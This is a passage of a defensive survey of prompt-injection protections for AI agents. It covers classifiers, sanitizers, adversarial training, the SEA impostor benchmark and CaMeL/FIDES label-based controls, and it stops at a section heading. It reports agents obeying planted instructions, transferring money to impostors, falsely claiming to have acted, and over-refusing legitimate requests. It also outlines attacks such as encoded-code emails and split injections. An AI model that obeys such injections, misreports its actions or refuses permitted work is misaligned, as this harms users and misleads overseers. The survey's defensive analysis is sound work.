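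A high score on a standard test can hide a tendency to raise false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't describe everyday use, but it would worry anyone who wanted an agent to read security reports.

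### When attacks are rare

Even a good classifier runs into trouble if hostile content is uncommon. Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results, of which 10 are hostile. The classifier catches 95% of the hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

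The company gets more than 100 false alarms for every real one. The same classifier would look excellent in a test where one result in ten was hostile, because about 91% of its alarms would be real.

For half of its alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless result in 10,500. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any classifier is that accurate. Wolf Defender raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless τ-bench results, but a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless results, about twenty times that limit, would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none.

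Long tasks make matters worse. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and each harmless result has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the result, the company interrupts its agents about 1,000 times to stop nine or ten attacks. That may be worthwhile for an agent that makes bank transfers, but hardly for one that summarises the news. If the alarm goes to a person, that person will see about 100 harmless results for every hostile one. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests, and people reviewing these alarms would probably do no better.

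Cleaning the result makes each mistake less harmful. The agent loses a sentence or a paragraph and carries on with the rest, so the company can use a lower threshold that catches more attacks. But the mistakes are harder to notice. A blocked page produces an error that someone can investigate, whereas if the cleaner removes a clause from a contract that the agent is summarising, the user gets a fluent summary without it.

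### Rewriting content

*PISanitizer* (2025) defines cleaning, or sanitization, as removing injected text before the main model sees it. A good cleaner has to remove the injection, work quickly and leave the model able to do its task. Designers disagree about how the cleaner should choose what to remove.

One approach is to remove suspicious sentences from a document. SONAR, the system in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), splits the document into sentences and scores how each one relates to the user's request. It removes sentences that differ sharply from the surrounding text or read like commands, along with neighbouring sentences that seem to be part of the same insertion. This preserves more of the document than blocking it would, but it only works if SONAR detects the attack.

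Another approach is to decide what to keep. *CausalArmor* (2026) instructs a model to remove commands and keep only the facts relevant to the user's request. The filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also works from the user's task and returns the cleaned result in its original format. Yu and colleagues' extraction method is the strictest because it keeps only the data the agent asked for.

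Extraction doesn't help when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise, so Yu and colleagues added a second step. They show the passage to a model and watch whether it responds by trying to call a tool. Plain information shouldn't prompt an action. If the model does try, the software asks it to remove the words that prompted the call. They compared this combination with other kinds of screening on AgentDojo, using the attack that worked best:

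| Screening | Harmless tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b | Attack success, gpt-oss-120b | Harmless tasks completed, Qwen3-32B | Attack success, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| Marking with delimiters | 70.1% | 23.3% | 80.4% | 25.1% |
| Classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| Extraction and tool-call test | 48.5% | 0.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

The combination stopped almost every attack, but with Qwen3-32B the agent completed little more than half as many harmless tasks as it did without screening. About half of that loss came from adding the tool-call test, which often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and removed it. With extraction alone, the same agent completed 63.9% of harmless tasks, and attack success averaged about 1% over three kinds of attack. Many users would be better served by extraction alone.

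The table doesn't represent classifiers fairly as a group, because Yu and colleagues used ProtectAI v2, which raised so many false alarms on harmless tool results in Liu's study. A classifier with fewer false alarms would stop fewer tasks. It could also turn out to be more practical than rewriting everything, since its false alarms would affect only the results it flags, while rewriting has a drawback for every result.

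A model that rewrites a hostile page also has to read it, so an attacker can try to manipulate the rewriter. This is less dangerous than manipulating the agent, because the rewriter needs no tools and can at worst return bad text. If the agent is expecting a date, there is little room for bad text. The cleaner in SPILLWAY avoids the problem by using fixed rules instead of a model, but it recognises only the patterns its designers thought of.

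### Text that gives no orders

OpenAI's objection to input filters was that good manipulation reads like ordinary information. Munirathinam's results support this, since the patterns missed most injections that contained no obvious command. A better classifier would catch more, but it would still have little to detect when an attacker writes like a colleague.

Defenders of rewriting reply that a rewriter doesn't need to detect the manipulation. If the user asks when a meeting starts and the screen lets only a time through, the agent will never read the rest of the invitation, however persuasive it is.

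This reply is strong for narrow questions but gets weaker as requests get broader. In OpenAI's example, the user asked about a new employee process, and the hostile email claimed that the assistant had permission to submit employee details as part of it. A rewriter instructed to keep relevant facts could well keep that claim, since it is relevant to the request. Even if the rewriter removed the order to send the details, the agent might act on the supposed permission.

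### A warning after the event

The screen also has to finish before the agent starts work on the content. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a case from October 2026 in which this didn't happen. Salt Labs, a group of security researchers, sent an email with hidden instructions to an account connected to an agent called Manus. Manus warned its owner about the instructions, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to follow them before a safeguard interrupted it.

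They then disguised simple test code with an unusual encoding. The agent tried to decode the text, which ran the code on the server where it was working. Manus again warned its owner, but only after the code had run. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

Manus recognised the email as suspicious, but too late to protect anything. A filter in front of the model might have stopped the email, but only if it could decode the disguised text or at least distrusted text it couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues suggest signs to look for, such as invisible characters and text that breaks into an unusually large number of tokens.

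Salt Labs drew a different lesson, that inspecting prompts is necessary but not sufficient and security must also cover what the agent does. The case supports this too, because running the code from the stranger's email in a restricted sandbox could have limited the damage even though every check on the text had failed.

### Harm that no single document reveals

Most of these screens examine one result at a time, so an attacker can spread a harmful instruction across several results. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studies attacks that split an instruction into fragments, each containing only part of the action, the target, the tool or the data. A separate cue directs the agent to find and combine the fragments but doesn't mention their purpose. A screen that checks each fragment alone may find nothing wrong, but the agent reads them all, because combining information from different places is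 a large part of what people use agents for.

A screen could examine everything the agent has read so far each time a new result arrives. This would take more computing and give a classifier much longer and more varied text than it was trained on. Looking for the cue to assemble an instruction from pieces might be easier, since few legitimate documents contain one.

Some manipulation is gradual, with each step moving the agent's output a little further from what the user wanted. This is partly why Zhang and colleagues want logs that cover the whole process. They would also compare different users' sessions and flag any document that keeps appearing at the top of the results for unrelated questions. This could expose a planted page that looks harmless in any one conversation, although some legitimate pages are popular too.

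This screening doesn't help if the content is simply false. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John. A tool result gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address passes the screening because it has the right format, is exactly what the agent needs, and doesn't prompt any tool call that the user didn't want.

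The false support number in the airline example passes screening for the same reasons. The refund form probably does too, since someone seeking a refund expects a page that asks for a booking reference. Screening is more likely to catch the instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, because it has nothing to do with a refund.

Rewriting may even make a false phone number harder to spot. A rewriter that extracts an airline's supposed number from a fertility clinic's hacked website discards the rest of the page, including the reason to doubt the number. The screen should at least pass on the page's address with the number.

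## The case for training the model to resist manipulation

The model is the only part of the system that has the phone number, the address of the page it came from and the user's question together. It could detect that a fertility clinic's website is an odd place to find an airline's support line. Other defences usually have less information. An inbound screen typically examines one tool result at a time, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never receives tool results. If judging a request requires checking whether it makes sense for this user and this task, given everything the agent has read so far, the model is best placed to do it.

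A resistant model would also protect every channel at once. Developers who rely on filters and rules need separate ones for tool results and tool descriptions, and new ones whenever the agent gains a capability. The model already reads all of that text, including instructions that an attacker has split across several documents. Its resistance would also protect the answers it gives the user. Resistance needn't make the agent less useful either, because the agent can ignore a planted instruction and continue with the task.

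Forged clicks and prompts hidden behind web links are exceptions, because the model receives them as requests from its user. Supporters of training can leave those cases to ordinary software, and their claim is strongest for text whose source is correctly labeled.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Instruction ranking teaches the model how much authority to give each role label, from the system's at the top to a tool's at the bottom. The developer builds training examples in which two instructions conflict, such as a user's request to summarise a web page and an order on that page to send an email. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction and penalises it for following the other. With enough examples, the model should apply the ranking to conflicts that were not in its training.

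An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result would fail at many ordinary tasks. If a user asks it to install a program, for example, it may need to follow the steps in the program's README file. Those steps have authority only through the user's request. The model therefore has to learn which instructions belong to the task, because ranking sources by authority isn't enough to identify them.

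This may be why models do better against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, than against indirect ones, which come from outside content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, the company's flagship model, withstood 99.99% of direct attacks in an internal test. It withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the same 99.99% against direct attacks for another model in the family. If the indirect figure in the title is right, GPT-6 Sol fails against indirect attacks about fourteen times as often as Astra.

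### Training against an automated attacker

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to improve it, work too slowly to produce enough training examples. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI therefore trained a language model to attack Atlas. This attacker model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before producing a final version. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, makes the attacker better at finding injections that work.

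OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently beat it and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning.

One attack that OpenAI found began with an email in the user's inbox that contained a prompt injection. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After OpenAI updated the agent, it recognised the injection and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

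*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that OpenAI has since built. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red gets a reward when an attack succeeds. The defenders get a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

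In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After practising on a simulation, it also successfully attacked an AI agent that controlled a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, cancel another customer's order, and order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50.

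OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which present the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker that it faced in the 0.05% test, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often. There is some evidence that resistance carries over to new attackers. Astra still refused at high rates when OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks from an attacker kept out of its training. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that unfold over several messages and has limited ability with injections in images. A model that learns from GPT-Red's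 attacks will get little practice against either.

### What the newest models withstand

OpenAI and Anthropic have retired older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Both now use harder benchmarks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. An attacker gets up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and the score is the chance that at least one succeeds.

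TechFeed describes the version in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government institutes. OpenAI's September version for Astra uses 1,810 attacks and covers the same three kinds of work.

| Model | Test | Success within 15 attempts |
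|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's, 1,130 attacks | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's, 1,130 attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's, 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's, 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |

The figures from Anthropic's test come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which also reports that a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, so differences between the tests may explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the 8.5% may not measure the effect of training alone.

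Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan test also shows the limits of its 99.79%, which is an average over single attacks from OpenAI's own automated attacker. The Gray Swan test uses attacks that Gray Swan's staff selected and gives the attacker repeated chances.

Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, did worst, at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the conclusions. Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia.

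A developer who builds an agent on a model like Nemotron gets almost no protection from the model. The case for training is therefore much stronger for companies that can choose a resistant model than for those limited to models they can run on their own computers.

The same model can resist attacks better in one channel than in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and additional safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

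This gap may be closing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, attributes the near-zero rate of successful attacks in Claude Code to the model's training together with auto mode and probes that look for injections. The best results therefore support training as one of several layers of defense.

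### When an impostor talks to the agent

These tests measure resistance to planted instructions. A model also has to resist ordinary persuasion. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model playing an impostor.

The tests use more than 30 simulated apps built around an invented user, whose profile includes relatives, bank accounts and passwords. The 320 tasks cover eight areas of life, such as payments, work and travel. Each area has five scenarios, each at four levels of difficulty and in both Chinese and English. GPT-5.4 plays the impostor in every task. It can only send messages from outside and cannot change the agent's instructions or plant text in tool results, so any harmful action is the agent's own decision.

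In one task, the impostor poses as the user's mother and claims that his father is in hospital. The impostor first asks for $50 for parking and food, then $100 for a prescription, and eventually uses a fake hospital bill and a fake login page. At the two easier levels, the agent can call the real relatives, who deny the story. At the third level, the impostor knows more about the user and nobody answers the phone. At the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the story.

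He and colleagues recorded five measures:

- The money or information that the user lost.
- The share of checkable claims that the agent checked.
- The turn in the conversation at which the agent recognised the attack.
- Whether the attack succeeded, meaning that the agent transferred money or leaked credentials.
- How often the agent claimed to have done something it had not done.

They also ran every task again with commands injected into the impostor's messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. The table shows some results on the Chinese tasks. The last two columns are for persuasion alone.

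| Model | Success with persuasion alone | Success with injected commands added | Claims checked | False claims of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 15.8% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% | 120 |

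The impostor deceived all 11 models at least some of the time. The average loss per task ranged from ¥53 for GPT-5.4 to ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agents often agreed to a trivial payment and then judged each larger request separately, without adding up the amounts.

On average, the agents checked only about 14.5% of the impostor's claims that they could have checked, although their standard instructions already told them to verify suspicious requests independently. Checking didn't guarantee safety either, since the impostor still succeeded three times out of four against DeepSeek-v4, which checked the most.

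Attacks succeeded much more often from the third level on, where the agent could no longer reach anyone. He et al. conclude that being able to verify a story is the main protection. This is plausible, but the impostor also knows far more about the user at that level, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The average score for recognising the attack was about turn 38. An agent that never recognised the attack scored the maximum number of turns, so the average probably reflects many agents missing the attack entirely rather than recognising it late.

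An agent might tell the impostor that it has called the police or sent the money when it hasn't used any tool. The user loses nothing if the agent only pretends to send the money, but an agent that does this can't be trusted with real errands. He et al. believe that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety came from such false claims. For GLM-5, another model they tested, a safety prompt cut attack success from 61.8% to 36.9% but raised the number of false claims from 187 to 221.

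GPT-5.4 had low rates, but it also refused many legitimate requests. When real contacts made such requests in Chinese, it completed only 27.5% of them and explicitly refused 45.0%, or 55.0% with the safety prompt. He and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-6, so its lead may also come partly from refusing too much.

### Resistance to persuasion and resistance to injection

The safety prompt added five rules, such as verifying a person's identity before any transfer. With these rules, persuasion alone had a success rate of only 0.6% against GPT-5.4, but injected commands raised it to 45.0%. Against Opus 4.6, injected commands lowered the success rate from 35.0% to 15.6%. He et al. suggest that Opus recognised the commands as a sign of an attack and became more cautious about the whole conversation.

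Both models changed in the same direction in English, but GPT-5.4 with the safety prompt was nearly immune only on the Chinese tasks. In English, persuasion alone succeeded against it 16.3% of the time, and adding injected commands raised this to 70.6%.

He and colleagues overstate their findings when they call the two kinds of resistance independent. They tested injection only in combination with persuasion. Models that did badly in one condition also tended to do badly in the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 across the 11 models (calculated from their published results). But a model can clearly be much better at one kind of resistance than the other, so a company that chooses a model for the injection score in its system card may get one that a patient impostor can persuade.

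### Teaching a small model to check

He and colleagues also developed a training method, META-SEA, and applied it to Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 writes practice attacks, carries them out against the small model and keeps notes on what worked, which it uses to improve the next attacks. GPT-5.4's own weights stay fixed. Qwen3-8B learns from the conversations by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each turn:

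rₜ = Σᵢ r_tool(aᵢ) + r_resist

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tool calls the agent makes in turn t. The agent gains points for checking a claim and loses points for transferring money, opening credentials or submitting a form. The second term is a bonus for resisting under pressure. At the end of the conversation, the agent gains one point if the attack failed and loses half a point if it succeeded. The training includes two legitimate requests for every three attacks, so the agent also has to learn when to help.

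The training cut attack success on the Chinese tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%, and from 86.2% to 51.3% when injected commands were added. The share of claims checked rose from 9.9% to 24.7%, and false claims of action fell from 120 to 37. Before training, Qwen3-8B carried out all the legitimate Chinese requests but checked first in only 12.5% of cases. After training, it completed 87.5% of these requests, nearly always after checking, and refused 5.0%. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed.

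Rewarding each turn seems to have mattered. In a smaller experiment with 40 tasks, a version rewarded only at the end of a conversation learned to refuse, but not to find out whether refusing was right. It checked 14.2% of claims, compared with 25.2% for the full method.

An automatically optimised safety prompt, by comparison, only reduced attack success to 73.8%. Training the model clearly worked better than instructing it here, at least for a small model. However, training and testing used the same attacker, GPT-5.4, and the same simulated apps, although the test tasks were new. The gain might be smaller against a different attacker. The trained model still fell for more than a third of the attacks.

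### When the agent makes the contact

The impostor opens the dialogue in every SEA task, so the results apply most directly to agents that strangers can message, and only partly to agents that fetch a hostile page. The impostor can adapt, which makes the attack stronger than fixed text. But an unexpected request for money is itself a warning sign, and an agent that went looking for a refund page gets no such warning. AgentBait showed that fixed pages can also deceive agents, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of attack using the same models and goals.

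The fourth level of SEA comes closer to reverse social engineering, because the agent contacts someone for help and reaches an accomplice. In one English conversation, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro used all five available channels to check the story. Accomplices answered on every one, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments. An assistant would be in the same position if it called a planted support number to ask whether a refund site is genuine. But the effect of adding accomplices varied between models, so SEA does not establish that agents generally trust people more after contacting them.

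OpenAI tested a case in which the agent makes the first contact. While working on a browsing task, the agent could find a simulated message board with posts that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in everyday use, but they suggest that better training helps when the agent finds the hostile text on its own.

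### Whether the problem can be solved

Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it does not guarantee protection the way a parameterised query does against SQL injection. Nobody can list in advance the inputs on which a model will fail, and an attacker who can keep trying has a reasonable chance of success even when the failure rate is very low.

OpenAI largely accepts this. It says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, and it compares the problem with scams and social engineering, which society has never eliminated either. It aims to find attacks before criminals do and to make them steadily harder and more expensive. OpenAI doesn't ask users to rely on training alone, and also recommends using Atlas logged out where possible and giving it narrow tasks.

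The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, and people can learn to recognise them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the models. On this view, the company has to fix the flaw, and the comparison shifts responsibility to users or makes failure seem acceptable.

The Decoder also argued that agents were unfit for banking or confidential documents while the flaw remained, and noted that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times in ten. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an earlier Decoder article, reports that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts comes from a different benchmark, but the improvement is probably real, and the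 figures that made agents look unusable in 2025 no longer describe the best models.

The Decoder is right that the developer should fix the flaw, since users can't retrain the model and a single weakness affects all of them. But its argument covers only attacks that contain a command. A model that separated commands from information perfectly could still accept a false support number or the story about the father in hospital. OpenAI's comparison with scams is a good one for these attacks, and the remedy is similar, because the model has to be trained not to accept a plausible story without checking it.

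Some attacks contain neither a command nor an obvious lie. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes one against Claude Code's auto mode. None of the 720 injections in an earlier independent test had succeeded. Rehberger, the researcher who had found ways around OpenAI's link checks, then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Without any harmful request, his website led the agent through a series of reasonable steps in an ordinary task, one of which ran his code.

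## The case for letting the origin of data decide which actions are allowed

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked because every step looked reasonable. A system that tracked where code came from could have refused to run the code in this attack because a stranger's website had supplied it, however reasonable the step looked.

Supporters of this approach argue that the text an agent reads and the action it proposes are not enough to decide whether the action is right. Suppose an agent is about to email a contract to an outside address. This is helpful if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the instruction came from a web page. The tool call is the same in both cases, and the wording of the instruction may be too. The system therefore has to record where each instruction and value came from, and check this before it acts.

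Ordinary software can do both jobs, because it only has to compare labels, not interpret the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) claims that with correct labels and policies, such a system provably prevents untrusted data from influencing consequential actions. No classifier or trained model has such a guarantee.

### How labels work

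Computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1970s as information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where the data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

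When the software combines two values, the result gets a label at least as strict as either of theirs. The symbol ⊔ stands for this operation:

T ⊔ U = U

{passenger, airline, insurer} ⊔ {passenger, airline, bank} = {passenger, airline}

A summary of nine trusted emails and one email from a stranger is untrusted under the first rule. The second rule lets people read a text based on two documents only if they may read both. The integrity label doesn't depend on whether the data is accurate, so a true statement on a public web page gets the same untrusted label as a false one.

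### CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores its answers in variables, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing their contents.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind found in his design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so a hostile line in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

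CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system, fixes this by tracking the data as well as the plan:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before the agent reads any outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps the results in variables.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, such as Bob's address, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.
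4. Each value carries labels for where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values it derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to the labels. For example, a policy may always allow the agent to read the latest email, but allow it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

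*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the fixed plan, hostile data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. The policies cover the remaining danger, a bad value in a legitimate step.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on more AI. It is less certain how much useful work CaMeL allows. Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) say that it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, but they did not run the test themselves, and their reference for CaMeL points to a different paper.

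### FIDES

In FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, the planning model chooses each step after seeing the previous result, as in the ordinary agent loop. The model reads trusted results directly, while the software puts each untrusted result in a variable.

The planning model can open a variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and policies then block many of the tools. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a restricted format. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no to whether there is a request. That answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time, which go into the calendar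 without the planner reading them.

FIDES relies on two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can also set rules for individual arguments. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message, so that the agent can send a colleague the results of a web search.

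Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected some scoring errors in the benchmark, 152 attacks had succeeded against a basic agent without policies. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policies reduced it to zero. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
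|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four sets of tasks fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES's lead over the basic agent with the same policies was about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model that handles the variables better. Both models are now old, so the drop in completion would probably be smaller with current ones.

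The zero is less impressive than it looks because the labels covered every attack from the start. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo plants an injection there in at least one test. The result confirms that the enforcement works, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant injections.

### Following the refund address

In the airline example, the value to follow is the web address of the refund form, because whoever controls that address will receive the booking details. Suppose the assistant runs on a system like CaMeL. Its policy allows it to submit a form only if the address is trusted and the site's owner may read the data. (This is an illustration, not a published test.)

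The user's request doesn't contain the form's address, so the planning model writes a program that searches the web, has the quarantined model extract the address from the results, takes the booking reference from the confirmation email and submits the form. The search tool labels its results untrusted because anyone can publish a web page, and the extracted address inherits that label. The booking reference came from an email between the airline and the passenger, so only those two may read it.

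When the program reaches the form, the interpreter checks both values. The address fails because it is untrusted. The booking reference fails because nothing shows that the site belongs to the airline. The interpreter then blocks the submission or asks the user. It doesn't have to detect the fraud, so the result is the same however closely the site copies the airline's.

Unfortunately, so would the airline's real website if the assistant had found it through the same search. The decision depends entirely on where the address came from:

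| Where the assistant got the address | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Trusted | The assistant submits the form |
| An email from the airline | Trusted, if the system can verify the sender | The assistant submits the form |
| A page found through a web search | Untrusted | The system blocks the form or asks the user |
| A search result that the user has vouched for | Trusted from then on | The assistant submits the form |

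Mail servers can verify which domain sent an email, but someone still has to tell the system which domain belongs to the airline. If the system asks the user, it can at least show that the address came from a web search and doesn't match the one in the booking email. This gives the user a reason for doubt that a bare request to submit the form would not provide.

A system could also catch the problem before the assistant does anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL with software that checks the whole program before it runs. One of their rules covers payments:

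AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means that the rule must hold at every point on every path through the program. The rest of the rule forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. A similar rule for refund forms would reject the program above before the first search. CaMeLoT also gives the planning model an explanation of how the program broke the rule, so the model could write a new program that takes the address from the booking email.

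### Asking the user less often

How often the system has to ask for approval matters, because an assistant that stopped at every unfamiliar address would be tiresome. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that earlier tests made label-based defences look worse than they are. Those tests compared the number of tasks a protected agent completed without human approval against the number completed by an unprotected agent that never needed permission. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask before most consequential actions.

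Kolluri and colleagues therefore also measured how many tasks an agent could complete without asking for approval. With o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without an approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, their new system built on FIDES, completed 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

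PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because its planning model has the labels and policies in advance and can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

But if a user endorses a hostile email, the protection no longer applies to anything the agent does with it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people fewer questions may therefore not be enough to make them answer well.

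PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, without requiring any approvals. Attacks hijacked the basic agent between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and the website. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

### Rules against combining capabilities

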